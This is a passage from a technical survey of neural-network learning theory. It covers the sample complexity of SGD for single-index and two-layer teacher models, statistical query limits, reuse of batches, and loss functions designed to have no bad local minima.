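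The next step is to bound the distance between the two gradients. For independent examples,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_t-\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2=\frac{V}{B},\qquad V=\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell(\theta_t;x,y)-\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

A neuron's gradient on one example is a number times the input $x$, and a Gaussian input has squared length about $d$. So $V$ is of order $d$, and the error has typical length $\sqrt{d/B}$. Concentration inequalities show that, with high probability, the error stays below this length at every update, up to logarithmic factors.

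It remains to show that the errors do not build up. Suppose that each batch gradient is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact one, and that $\nabla L$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Then the gap $e_t$ between the sampled path and the exact path satisfies

$$e_{t+1}\le(1+\eta\beta)\,e_t+\eta\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\bigl(e^{\beta\eta t}-1\bigr).$$

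Here $\eta t$ is the training time in gradient flow. If the exact flow finishes in time of order $\log d$, the exponential is a power of $d$, and polynomially large batches can offset it. For a single neuron with information exponent 3, the flow takes time of order $\sqrt d$, so the bound is exponential in $\sqrt d$ and of no use.

Papers on the population loss sometimes leave the extension to finite samples to the reader. Zhou and Ge, for example, state that standard concentration tools extend their theorem to polynomially many examples, but they do not say how many examples are needed.

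Tracking only the overlap $\rho$ with the teacher, instead of all the weights, gives a much smaller estimate of the batch size $B$ needed. At a random start $\rho$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, so with information exponent $s$ the exact gradient has a component towards the teacher of order $\rho^{s-1}=d^{-(s-1)/2}$. For the whole error vector to be shorter than this, $B$ must be well above $d^s$. But the error points in a random direction, and only its component along the teacher's weight vector, of size about $1/\sqrt B$, changes the overlap directly. Keeping that component smaller than the exact gradient's takes a batch of only about $d^{s-1}$. For $d=100$ and $s=3$, the estimate falls from a million examples to ten thousand.

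### One pass through the data

SGD does not need such a large batch at any single update. One-pass SGD uses one new example per update, and although the noise in each update is far larger than the signal, it averages out over many updates. With steps of length $\delta/d$, the overlap near the start changes roughly as

$$\rho_{t+1}\approx\rho_t+\frac{\delta}{d}\bigl(C\rho_t^{\,s-1}+\xi_t\bigr),$$

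where $\xi_t$ is noise with mean zero and bounded variance. Ben Arous and colleagues compared the accumulated effects of the two terms. Over $T$ updates the noise adds up to about $\delta\sqrt T/d$, because successive errors partly cancel. This total must not exceed the initial overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, so $T$ can be at most about $d/\delta^2$.

For $s\ge3$, the signal takes about $d^{s/2}/\delta$ updates to raise the overlap to a constant, as in the exact case. Both conditions can hold only if $\delta$ is at most about $d^{1-s/2}$. With the largest such $\delta$, the number of updates is $d^{s-1}$, and each update uses a new example. The table compares this with the exact gradient, leaving out constant factors.

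| Information exponent | Updates with the exact gradient ($\delta=1$) | For $d=100$ | Examples for one-pass SGD | For $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d$ | 100 | $d$ | 100 |
| 2 | $d\log d$ | 460 | $d\log d$ | 460 |
| 3 | $d^{3/2}$ | 1,000 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| 4 | $d^2$ | 10,000 | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD fails if the number of examples is well below these counts. They also proved that it succeeds if the counts are multiplied by $\log d$ for exponent 2 and by $(\log d)^2$ for higher exponents. At $d=100$ these factors are about 5 and 21, so the guarantee for exponent 3 requires about 210,000 examples. Both theorems restrict the step size and require the weight vector to stay at length one. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries (2026)* gives a similar lower bound of roughly $d^{\max(s-1,1)}$ updates for ordinary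 SGD, without the constraint on length.

When the exponent is at least 2, SGD uses almost all of its data to escape the region near zero overlap. After that, about $d$ further examples are enough, whatever the exponent. In runs with $d=3000$ from random starts, Ben Arous and colleagues gave SGD 300,000 examples for the activation $z^2$ and 90 million for $z^3-3z$, and it used most of them to escape. From a starting overlap of 0.5, SGD converged quickly for both activations and stayed close to the path of the exact gradient. The paths from random starts varied widely from run to run. The exact gradient is therefore a good model of training only after SGD has escaped the region near zero overlap.

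### Learning the features in one large step

Another method avoids following a long path by taking a single large gradient step. If the gradient at initialisation already contains the relevant directions, this step can put them into the first layer, and the rest of training can be an ordinary convex problem. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) used this method in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* to learn a polynomial $f_*$ of degree $p$ that depends on only $r$ of the $d$ directions in a Gaussian input.

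They first subtract the average and the best linear fit from the labels. The network starts with its neurons in cancelling pairs, so its output is zero. For a neuron with output weight $a_j$ and a weight vector $w_j$ of length one, the population gradient is then

$$\nabla_{w_j}L=-2a_j\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_*(x)\,x\,\mathbf 1\{w_j\cdot x\ge0\}\bigr]\approx-2a_j\,\frac{Hw_j}{\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad H=\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2f_*(x)].$$

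The matrix $H$ is the average second derivative of the target. It maps every vector into the space of relevant directions, and Damian and colleagues assume that it has rank $r$, so its range covers every relevant direction. The first gradient step, with step size $\eta_1$, includes weight decay of strength $1/\eta_1$, which cancels the initial weights exactly and leaves only the gradient. The algorithm then draws new random biases, freezes the first layer and fits the output weights with ordinary weight decay.

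Suppose the target is $f_*(x)=(h_2(u\cdot x)+h_4(u\cdot x))/\sqrt2$, with a unit vector $u$ as its single relevant direction. The degree-four part averages out of the second derivative, so $H=uu^\top$. Then $Hw_j=(u\cdot w_j)\,u$, and after one exact step every neuron points along $u$ or $-u$. For $d=100$, a typical $u\cdot w_j$ is 0.1, so $Hw_j/\sqrt{2\pi}$ has length 0.04. With $n$ examples and no label noise, the sampling error in the same expectation has a typical length of about $\sqrt{55/n}$, which falls below 0.04 once $n$ exceeds about 34,000.

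In general the signal has length of order $1/\sqrt d$ and the error has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the method needs $n$ of order $d^2$. One-pass SGD can find a single direction of this kind with about $d\log d$ examples because the signal grows as the overlap grows, whereas a single step has to detect the signal when it is weakest.

The full theorem requires about $d^2r+dr^p$ examples, ignoring logarithms and the conditioning of $H$. For $d=100$, $r=1$ and $p=4$ this is about 10,000, compared with $d^p=10^8$ for kernel methods. In an experiment with $d=10$, Damian and colleagues trained networks of 100 and 1,000 neurons on the target above. The one-step method reached almost zero excess error, while random features and the neural tangent kernel fitted only the quadratic half of the target. The learned first layer can also be reused for a new target with the same relevant directions,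 and refitting the output weights then takes a number of examples that does not depend on $d$. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) builds on this analysis to prove that a small synthetic training set can encode the same directions.

The number of samples needed for the single step depends on how strong the signal is, and correlated inputs can make the signal much stronger. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) divides the $d$ input coordinates into $N$ clusters. Each cluster $i$ has a hidden random sign $s_i$, and every coordinate in the cluster is a noisy copy of that sign, $x_j=s_i\xi_j$, where $\xi_j$ has mean $m_j$. The label is an arbitrary function $f(s_1,\dots,s_N)$ of the hidden signs. One motivation is groups of genes controlled by a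 few biological programs.

When the output weights are tiny, the network's own output hardly affects the gradient. Its population value for coordinate $j$ of a weight vector $w$ is then, up to a common factor,

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_j]\approx m_j\,\mathbb{E}[f(s)\,s_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)].$$

The expectation on the right is the same for all coordinates in a cluster, so one step moves their weights together, in proportion to $m_j$. The length of this signal is of order $\sqrt v$, where $v=\sum_jm_j^2$. The sampling error is again about $\sqrt{d/B}$, so the batch only has to be larger than about $d/v$. If a typical coordinate carries a constant amount of signal, $v$ is proportional to $d$ and the required batch size hardly grows with the dimension. Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that a batch of order $\log^2d$ is enough for the first layer when $N$ is fixed.

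Both theorems assume that the layers are trained one at a time, and the theorem for clusters also assumes a polynomial activation of degree at least $2^N$. In their experiments, Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers together with standard SGD.

### Statistical queries

Sample counts for one algorithm don't show whether a cleverer use of gradients could do better. Theorists use the statistical query model to prove limits for many algorithms at once. A learner in this model chooses a function $\phi(x,y)$ and receives the expected value $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]$ with an error of up to $\tau$, which an adversary may choose. The learner never sees individual examples. In a correlational query, the function must have the form $y\,\phi(x)$.

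Population gradient descent on the squared loss fits the correlational version. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}(f(x;\theta)-y)^2=-2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)]+2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)],$$

and only the first term depends on the labels.

Damian and colleagues used this to show that their condition on $H$ matters. Their argument uses targets $h_s(u\cdot x)$ with unknown direction $u$. In high dimension, there are very many unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are all of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. By the Hermite identity, their targets have correlations of order $d^{-s/2}$, so they are nearly orthogonal functions. If $\tau^2$ is well above $d^{-s/2}$, a single function $\phi$ can have a correlation above $\tau$ with only about $1/\tau^2$ of them. For all the others, zero is a permitted answer and gives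 the learner almost no information. A learner with polynomially many queries therefore needs $\tau$ to be at most about $d^{-s/4}$.

An average over $n$ examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$. Setting $\tau$ equal to this gives $n\approx d^{s/2}$, which is 1,000 examples for $d=100$ and $s=3$. Theorists have reached this count with one-pass SGD on a smoothed loss. But converting $\tau$ to $n$ this way is only a heuristic, as Damian and colleagues stress, because sampling errors are random and the model allows adversarial ones. More seriously, the model does not cover the practice of training on the same examples repeatedly.

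### Using the same examples twice

Practitioners usually make several passes through a training set, and this can break the correlational limit. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, show the mechanism with one neuron that starts at $w=0$ and takes two steps on the same example $(x,y)$. If only the part of the gradient that contains the label counts, the result is

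$$w^{(2)}=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x+\eta\,y\,\sigma'\bigl(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\,y\bigr)\,x.$$

The first step adds a multiple of $yx$ to the weights. This changes the neuron's inner product with the same input by $\eta\,\sigma'(0)\|x\|^2y$, which is a constant times $y$ if $\eta$ is about $1/d$. The second gradient therefore contains a nonlinear function of the label, even though the loss is the squared loss. On a fresh input, the change would be smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ and would carry no information about the new label.

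A nonlinear function of the label can be much easier to learn from than the label itself. Let $y=h_3(z)$ with $z=w_*\cdot x$. The information exponent is 3, so $\mathbb{E}[yz]=0$ and the label has no linear correlation with the teacher's direction. But its cube does:

$$\mathbb{E}[y^3z]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(z^3-3z)^3z]}{6\sqrt6}=\frac{324}{6\sqrt6}\approx22.$$

The cubed label has information exponent 1. Expanding $\sigma'$ in powers of $y$ produces such terms if the activation has the right coefficients.

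Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that this works for a full batch whose size is proportional to $d$. The first step makes what they call hidden progress. The weights have no overlap with the teacher yet, but the neurons' outputs on the training examples already depend on the labels. After the second step, the overlap has a constant size. The theorem covers every target for which some polynomial function of the label correlates with the teacher's direction. It assumes a suitable step size and weight decay, and fixed output weights.

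In simulations with $d=5000$ and batches of 15,000 examples, a ReLU neuron gained a clear overlap with the teacher $h_3$ after two steps on the same batch, but none when each step used a new batch. Neither method worked for the even teacher $h_4$. Any function of an even label is also even, so it has no linear correlation with the teacher's direction. Dandi and colleagues proved that no constant number of steps is enough in this case.

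Lee and colleagues used the idea to prove a full learning guarantee. They define the generative exponent $s_*$ as the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels. It is at most 2 for every polynomial. Their algorithm takes two steps on each fresh batch and learns the target with about $d^{\max(s_*-1,1)}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For polynomials this is close to $d$, the smallest number any method could use, although the constant grows exponentially with the degree. This result and the work of Dandi and colleagues together disproved a 2023 conjecture that reuse could not bring the count below $d^{s/2}$.

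The guarantee still depends on a modified algorithm that trains the layers separately, gives the neurons specially chosen random activations, and moves the weights only part of the way after each pair of steps. But the effect also appears in plainer training. Lee and colleagues trained the first and second layers of a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on the target $h_3$. Repeated gradient descent on one batch reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, while SGD on fresh examples reached no useful overlap even after more than $d^2$ examples.

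SGD can also transform the labels without reusing examples. *From Information to Generative Exponent (2025)* shows that changing the learning rate can move SGD from the regime of one exponent to that of the other, and notes that earlier work achieved the same with different loss functions. It also points out that the best proven sample counts for full-batch gradient flow on the squared loss still depend on the information exponent, which is puzzling because this method reuses every example continuously. One reason is that when the weights depend on the data, a proof usually has to control the gradient error at all possible weights together, which takes more examples than controlling it along a single path.

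A transformation of the labels cannot bring an even target below exponent 2, so it cannot remove the factor of $\log d$ in the one-pass count. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, asked whether repeated use of the data can remove it in another way. For the activation $z^2$, with a loss that rewards correlation with the labels and weights of length one, the answer is no. Gradient flow on $n$ examples then converges to the top eigenvector of

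$$A=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

The expected value of $A$ has eigenvalue 6 along the teacher and 2 in all other directions. But one example with an unusually large label adds an eigenvalue of order $d\log n/n$, which hides the teacher's direction unless $n$ is at least of order $d\log d$.

Capping the activation at a large constant $M$ removes these outliers. Kovačević and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient flow then finds the teacher approximately with a number of examples proportional to $d$, whereas one-pass SGD with the same activation and the usual step sizes still needs $d\log d$. For the squared loss, they proved that full-batch gradient descent from a very small initialisation recovers the teacher exactly, with a search phase of order $\log d$ steps followed by convergence at a geometric rate. Here the gain is only a factor of $\log d$, but it comes from plain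 gradient descent on an unmodified loss. A lower bound for exact gradients or fresh examples therefore need not hold for ordinary multi-pass training, so population analysis can overstate how hard a target is to learn.

### Networks built to simulate other algorithms

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath, Malach and colleagues, 2021) shows how much SGD can learn when the theorist is free to choose the network. The answer depends on how the batch size $b$ compares with the precision $\rho$ to which gradients are rounded. Here $\rho$ is not the overlap of the earlier formulas.

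If $b\rho^2$ is large enough, SGD can learn exactly what statistical queries can learn. The sampling noise in a batch average is about $1/\sqrt b$, and rounding to a coarser precision than this leaves little besides the expected value. Their labels take only two values, and in that case the restriction to correlational queries hardly matters. With labels $\pm1$, every query splits into a part without the label and a correlational part:

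$$\phi(x,y)=\frac{\phi(x,1)+\phi(x,-1)}2+y\,\frac{\phi(x,1)-\phi(x,-1)}2.$$

If instead $b\rho$ is small enough, SGD can simulate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples. One example changes a batch average by about $1/b$, so its contribution survives rounding if the precision is finer than that. For $b=1000$, the two thresholds are precisions of roughly 0.03 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Abbe and Sandon had earlier proved the simulation result for batches of one example.

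The difference is large for parity functions, which record whether the number of ones in some unknown subset of the input bits is odd or even. Different parities are exactly uncorrelated on uniformly random inputs, so a statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries or exponentially small errors. A learner that sees individual examples can find the subset easily, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination solves the system with slightly more equations than there are bits. SGD with small batches and fine precision can therefore learn parities on a network that carries out Gaussian elimination.

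Such a network is essentially a computer written as a differentiable formula. Some of its weights serve as memory, and the builder chooses their initial values. The builder also arranges the connections so that gradient updates write the bits of each new example into memory and then run the next steps of the chosen algorithm. The network has polynomial size, but the learning algorithm has to be built into it from the start.

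The theorem therefore shows that no limit on SGD can hold for every architecture and initialisation. It gives no reason to expect a standard network with random initial weights to learn parities, or anything else that Gaussian elimination can find, because the proof uses a purpose-built network and does not suggest that SGD would create one. Numerical precision is a lesser obstacle, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic resolves relative differences of about one part in ten million, which is fine enough for typical batch sizes.

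## Replacing the loss with one that has no bad minima

Another approach, known as landscape design, is to keep the network small and ordinary and change the loss. For two-layer teachers with Gaussian inputs, Ge and colleagues rewrote the squared population loss in a form that helps to explain its bad minima, then built a different loss whose local minima all give the teacher's neurons. The theorem for the new loss is strong, but estimating the loss takes far more examples, and its formula depends on the input distribution.

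### The squared loss as a sum of tensor problems

A tensor of order $k$ is an array of numbers with $k$ indices, so a vector has order 1 and a matrix has order 2. Any vector $w$ gives a tensor $w^{\otimes k}$ whose entries are the products of $k$ coordinates of $w$. Multiplying two such tensors entry by entry and adding up gives $(u\cdot v)^k$, which is exactly the power that appears in the Hermite series for a pair of neurons. For weight vectors of length one, the squared population loss therefore splits into one complete square for each degree:

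$$L=\sum_{k\ge0}c_k^2\,f_k,\qquad f_k=\Bigl\|\sum_i a_i^*(w_i^*)^{\otimes k}-\sum_i a_i\,w_i^{\otimes k}\Bigr\|_F^2.$$

Label noise only adds a constant to $L$. Minimising $L$ means solving infinitely many tensor-matching problems at once with the same weights. The term $f_1$ compares the weighted sums of the weight vectors, $f_2$ compares two matrices, and so on.

The low degrees do not determine the neurons. If the teacher has $d$ orthonormal weight vectors and all its output weights are 1, its degree-two tensor is the identity matrix, and any other orthonormal set gives the same matrix. The degree-four tensor determines the neurons up to sign, but for the ReLU its coefficient $c_4^2$ is only $1/(48\pi)\approx0.007$, compared with 0.25 for degree one and 0.08 for degree two.

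*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that different degrees can also pull the weights in conflicting directions. Apart from degree one, the ReLU has only even degrees, and an even-degree tensor stays the same when $w$ becomes $-w$. A student neuron pointing exactly away from its teacher neuron therefore matches it in every term except $f_1$. Turning the student neuron round would raise the even terms on the way, whereas tilting the other neurons lowers $f_1$ immediately. The bad minimum for six neurons described earlier looks like this kind of compromise, because the student's weight vectors add up to $5\times0.31-0.60=0.95$ along the sixth teacher neuron, close to the teacher's 1.

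A single term can also trap gradient descent. *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition* (2021) reports numerical examples of bad minima for degree three alone, with 12 orthonormal target vectors in 12 dimensions. *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (2020) constructs a bad minimum for a tensor-matching loss with more student components than the target needs.

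### Keeping only degrees two and four

The first remedy of Ge and colleagues was to drop most of the terms. The labels still come from a ReLU teacher, but the student uses the activation $c_2h_2+c_4h_4$. Its output is orthogonal to every other degree of the labels, so the squared loss becomes

$$L'=c_2^2f_2+c_4^2f_4+\text{constant},$$

where the constant comes from the part of the labels that the student cannot fit. The conflict over signs disappears, because $w$ and $-w$ now give the same output. In simulations, SGD on this loss recovered the teacher when the weight vectors stayed at length one.

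Ge and colleagues conjectured that $\alpha f_2+\beta f_4$ has no bad local minima for reasonable constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, provided the teacher's weights are in general position, meaning free of special coincidences. They could not prove this, and it appears to be still open. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020) describes gradient descent on this sum as a challenging open question, but studies students with extra neurons. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) uses the tensor form to analyse the full squared loss with weight decay, for even activations and orthonormal teachers. It follows gradient flow from a random start, and such a result would not rule out bad minima elsewhere on the loss surface.

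### How the objective G works

To get a theorem, Ge and colleagues designed a more elaborate loss. They began with a function from earlier work on tensor decomposition. For an orthonormal teacher and $d$ student vectors of length one, let

$$P=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne k}(w_i^*\cdot w_j)^2(w_i^*\cdot w_k)^2.$$

This adds a penalty whenever two student neurons overlap with the same teacher neuron. The penalty is zero only when each student neuron matches a different teacher neuron, up to sign. If all student vectors but one are fixed, $P$ is a quadratic function of the remaining one, and minimising a quadratic on the sphere is an eigenvector problem with no bad minima. The earlier work showed that $P$ has no bad minima even when all the vectors vary together.

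Unfortunately, the labels reveal only sums in which teacher neuron $i$ carries its output weight $a_i^*$. The weighted version of $P$ can have bad minima when the largest output weight is more than twice the smallest. Ge and colleagues give an example in four dimensions. Let the teacher's weight vectors be the coordinate axes $e_1,\dots,e_4$, with output weights 1, 3, 3 and 3, and let the student be

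$$w_1=w_2=e_1,\qquad w_3=e_2,\qquad w_4=\frac{e_3+e_4}{\sqrt2}.$$

Two student neurons share $e_1$, and one sits halfway between $e_3$ and $e_4$. Counting each pair once, tilting $w_1$ by a small angle $\epsilon$ towards $e_3$ reduces its overlap penalty with $w_2$ by about $\epsilon^2$ but adds a penalty with $w_4$ of $3\cdot\epsilon^2\cdot\tfrac12=1.5\,\epsilon^2$. Tilting towards $e_4$ adds the same penalty, and tilting towards $e_2$ adds $3\epsilon^2$, so the student is stuck.

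The cure is a second term that lowers the loss when a student neuron lines up with a single teacher neuron. The full objective is

$$G=C\sum_i a_i^*\Bigl[\sum_{j\ne k}(w_i^*\cdot w_j)^2(w_i^*\cdot w_k)^2-\frac{\mu}{12}\sum_j(w_i^*\cdot w_j)^4\Bigr]+\lambda\sum_j\bigl(\|w_j\|^2-1\bigr)^2,$$

where $C$ is a positive multiple of $|c_4|$. In the example, the $\mu$ term makes $w_4$ slide to $e_3$ or $e_4$. This leaves the other axis free, and $w_1$ can then move there. The $\mu$ term would not work alone, since all the student neurons could settle on the same teacher neuron. The $\lambda$ term replaces the constraint that weight vectors have length one. It shifts the minima slightly, to lengths a little above one.

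### Estimating G without the teacher

The formula for $G$ contains the unknown teacher, but the labels carry the information needed to estimate it. Define

$$q(v,x)=(v\cdot x)^4-6\|v\|^2(v\cdot x)^2+3\|v\|^4,$$

which equals $\sqrt{24}\,h_4(v\cdot x)$ when $v$ has length one. By the Hermite identity, multiplying by the label and averaging keeps only the degree-four part of the teacher:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,q(v,x)]=\sqrt{24}\,c_4\sum_i a_i^*(w_i^*\cdot v)^4.$$

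The left-hand side depends only on the examples and a vector $v$ chosen by the algorithm. Setting $v=w_j$ gives the $\mu$ term. The overlap penalty follows from the identity $(s+t)^4+(s-t)^4-2s^4-2t^4=12s^2t^2$. Combining the values of $q$ at $w_j+w_k$, $w_j-w_k$, $w_j$ and $w_k$ in the same way gives the product of squares for the pair $w_j, w_k$. The algorithm also needs the sign of $c_4$, which is negative for the ReLU, because with the wrong sign it would maximise the overlaps.

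$G$ does not contain the student's output weights, so a separate step recovers them after training has found the weight vectors. For a ReLU teacher, $\mathbb{E}[y\,(w\cdot x)]=\tfrac12\sum_i a_i^*(w_i^*\cdot w)$, so a student vector matching teacher neuron $i$ up to sign gives $\pm a_i^*/2$. The absolute value gives the output weight, and the sign shows whether to flip the vector.

### The theorem

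Ge and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, an orthonormal teacher with as many neurons as input coordinates, positive output weights and an activation with $c_4\ne0$. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest output weight. If $\mu\le0.01/\kappa$ and $\lambda$ is at least 100 times the largest output weight, then every local minimum of $G$ is global and gives the teacher's weight vectors, up to order, sign and the small change in length. Every saddle point has a direction along which $G$ curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. SGD with fresh examples therefore comes within $\varepsilon$ of a global minimum in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, without a special starting point.

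The proof first considers one student vector $x$ with the others fixed. In coordinates along the teacher's neurons, the loss is

$$h(x)=\sum_i\alpha_ix_i^2-\sum_i\beta_ix_i^4+\lambda(\|x\|^2-1)^2$$

plus a constant, where $\alpha_i$ measures how much the other student neurons already overlap with teacher neuron $i$, and $\beta_i$ is proportional to $\mu a_i^*$. Suppose the gradient is zero at a point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both nonzero. Then $2\alpha_i+4\lambda(\|x\|^2-1)=4\beta_ix_i^2$ for $i=1,2$. Let $v$ be the unit vector in the plane of these two coordinates that is perpendicular to $x$. The second derivative along $v$ is

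$$\sum_{i=1,2}\bigl(4\beta_ix_i^2-12\beta_ix_i^2\bigr)v_i^2=-8\sum_{i=1,2}\beta_ix_i^2v_i^2<0.$$

The point is therefore not a minimum, so at a minimum each student vector lies along a single teacher neuron. If two student vectors lie along the same teacher neuron, some other teacher neuron has no student, and tilting one of the two towards that neuron can lower the loss. This last step needs a small $\mu$, because the $\mu$ term also keeps student vectors in place.

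The guarantee is polynomial but can be weak. With 50 neurons, equal output weights of 1 and $\mu=0.01$, the guaranteed downward curvature at a saddle is only about $2\times10^{-6}$, so escape could still be very slow. Ge and colleagues also prove that polynomially many examples are enough, but they do not try to find a small exponent.

The result extends to teachers whose weight vectors are linearly independent but not orthogonal. The length penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_j\bigl(\sum_i a_i^*(w_i^*\cdot w_j)^2-1\bigr)^2$, which measures length relative to the teacher. The algorithm can estimate this penalty from degree-two averages. At a minimum of the loss, inverting and transposing the student's weight matrix gives the teacher's neurons up to scale. If the teacher has fewer neurons than inputs, a little weight decay removes the parts of the student that the labels do not determine. The theorem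 does not cover teachers with more neurons than inputs or with negative output weights.

*Recovering the Lowest Layer of Deep Networks with High Threshold Activations* (2019) designs a loss for deeper teacher networks. In the simplest case, where the weight vectors of the teacher's lowest layer are orthonormal, it searches for one unit vector at a time using a Hermite polynomial of even degree at least four. The only local optima are those weight vectors and their negatives.

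### What the better surface costs

Ge and colleagues compared the three losses on a ReLU teacher with 50 inputs, 50 orthonormal neurons and output weights of 1. They used no label noise and drew fresh examples at every step.

| Loss | Examples per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss with a ReLU student | 256 | None of five runs found the teacher |
| Squared loss with degrees two and four | 8,192 | Found the teacher |
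| $G$ | 262,144 | Found the teacher |

For the ReLU student, they cut the step size repeatedly, to below $10^{-9}$, so noise does not explain the failure. With $G$, the error in the weights rose and fell before it settled. They attribute this to SGD passing close to a saddle point.

Each step on $G$ used 1,024 times as many examples as a step on the ReLU loss, and a rough calculation explains why. The label is a sum of 50 ReLU outputs and has a typical size of 20. When $w$ has length one, $q(w,x)$ has mean zero and a typical size of $\sqrt{24}\approx4.9$, so the product of the label and $q(w,x)$ is around 100 in size on a single example. The average of this product is only about $-0.4$, even when $w$ already matches a teacher neuron. It takes about 60,000 examples to average the noise in this one quantity down to the size of the signal.

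The ordinary squared loss avoids this problem near a solution, because its gradient is proportional to the student's error on each example, and without label noise that error vanishes as the student approaches the teacher. The gradient of $G$ always contains the whole label. A loss with no bad minima can therefore take far more resources to minimise than one that has them. Adding a few student neurons, as Safran and Shamir did, takes far fewer resources, but the student then has more neurons than the teacher.

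### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The polynomial $q$ isolates degree four only when the inputs are Gaussian. Gao, Makkuva and colleagues (2018), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions*, replaced it with a function built from the input density $p$. The fourth-order score function is the tensor

$$S_4(x)=\frac{\nabla^4p(x)}{p(x)},$$

which contains all the fourth derivatives of the density, divided by the density. Integrating by parts four times gives $\mathbb{E}[g(x)S_4(x)]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla^4g(x)]$ for suitable functions $g$. Each derivative of a neuron $\sigma(w_i^*\cdot x)$ brings out another factor of $w_i^*$, so

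$$\mathbb{E}[y\,S_4(x)]=\sum_i a_i^*\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^{(4)}(w_i^*\cdot x)]\,(w_i^*)^{\otimes4}.$$

This is the same kind of tensor as before, and Gao and colleagues used it to build a loss with the same three parts as $G$. Their theorem has the same form, except that it requires all the products $a_i^*\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^{(4)}(w_i^*\cdot x)]$ to have the same sign instead of requiring positive output weights.

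The loss now requires the density of the inputs, or at least its fourth derivatives divided by its value at every training point. Gao and colleagues first tested the loss with a known density. They trained on 8,192 examples, each with 50 coordinates drawn independently from a Laplace distribution. Gradient descent found the teacher with the new loss, but stopped at worse points with $G$ and with the squared loss. The Laplace density has a sharp peak at zero, where it is not smooth, so this test goes slightly beyond the theory.

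If the density is unknown, the method has to estimate it. Gao and colleagues fit a polynomial of degree $r$ to the logarithm of the density around each point. Their bound on the error in $S_4$ shrinks with the number of examples $n$ as

$$n^{-(r-3)/(2r+2+d)}.$$

With $r=4$ and two inputs, halving this bound takes about 4,000 ($2^{12}$) times as many examples, and with 50 inputs it takes about $10^{18}$ ($2^{60}$) times as many. Higher-degree polynomials improve the rate if the density is smooth enough, but fitting them takes a lot of computation. The experiments with an estimated density used only two inputs. On a mixture of two Gaussians, the new loss still led to the teacher, while $G$ led to a bad minimum. For inputs such as photographs, estimating fourth derivatives of the density could well be harder than the original learning problem.

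### Projecting the gradient instead

Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, keep the squared loss and change the gradient. Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels are noisy values of a degree-$k_0$ polynomial that may depend on every direction. They use a very wide two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, and add a trainable linear combination of fixed features that record which neurons were active at initialisation. Without these features, the network's kernel could not represent the odd-degree parts of the target from degree three upwards.

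The gradient of the squared loss is a combination of the errors on the $n$ training examples. Before each step, Yang and Li project the vector of errors $e_t$ onto the top $r_0$ eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Here $r_0$ is the number of independent polynomials of degree up to $k_0$ on the sphere, which is of order $d^{k_0}$. For $d=100$ and $k_0=2$ it is 5,150. If $K$ is the kernel matrix divided by $n$ and $\Pi$ is the projection, the errors then follow

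$$e_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta K\Pi)\,e_t.$$

Training does not change the parts of the error outside the chosen subspace, where most of the label noise lies. The network therefore fits only the noise in about $r_0$ of the $n$ directions, which suggests a test error of order $r_0/n$. Yang and Li prove a bound of order $d^{k_0}/n$, and no method can improve on it in general by more than a factor that depends on the allowed failure probability. If the degree is unknown, they train with successively lower degrees and look for a jump in the training error, which works if none of the target's coefficients is too small.

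The theorem needs at least $d^{2k_0}$ examples and a width of about $(n/d^{k_0})^{25/2}\,d^{5/2}$. For $d=100$ and $k_0=2$, ignoring constants, this means $10^8$ examples, $10^4$ steps and $10^{55}$ neurons.

Yang and Li's network stays in the kernel regime as defined here, although they say their result goes beyond the usual kernel limit because the projection discards the parts of the kernel's function space that the target does not use. Each hidden weight vector moves by at most about the number of steps divided by the square root of the width, which is less than $10^{-23}$ in the example. They also prove that the trained network equals a function from a fixed $r_0$-dimensional kernel subspace plus a small error. The training inputs and the initial kernel determine this subspace, and the labels can affect only the choice of degree.

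The projection therefore does not learn features, and it does not benefit when the target depends on only one direction. For a degree-four polynomial of this kind, the guarantee still requires at least $d^8$ examples, whereas the batch-reusing method of Lee and colleagues needs close to $d$.

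## Weight decay and noise in very wide networks

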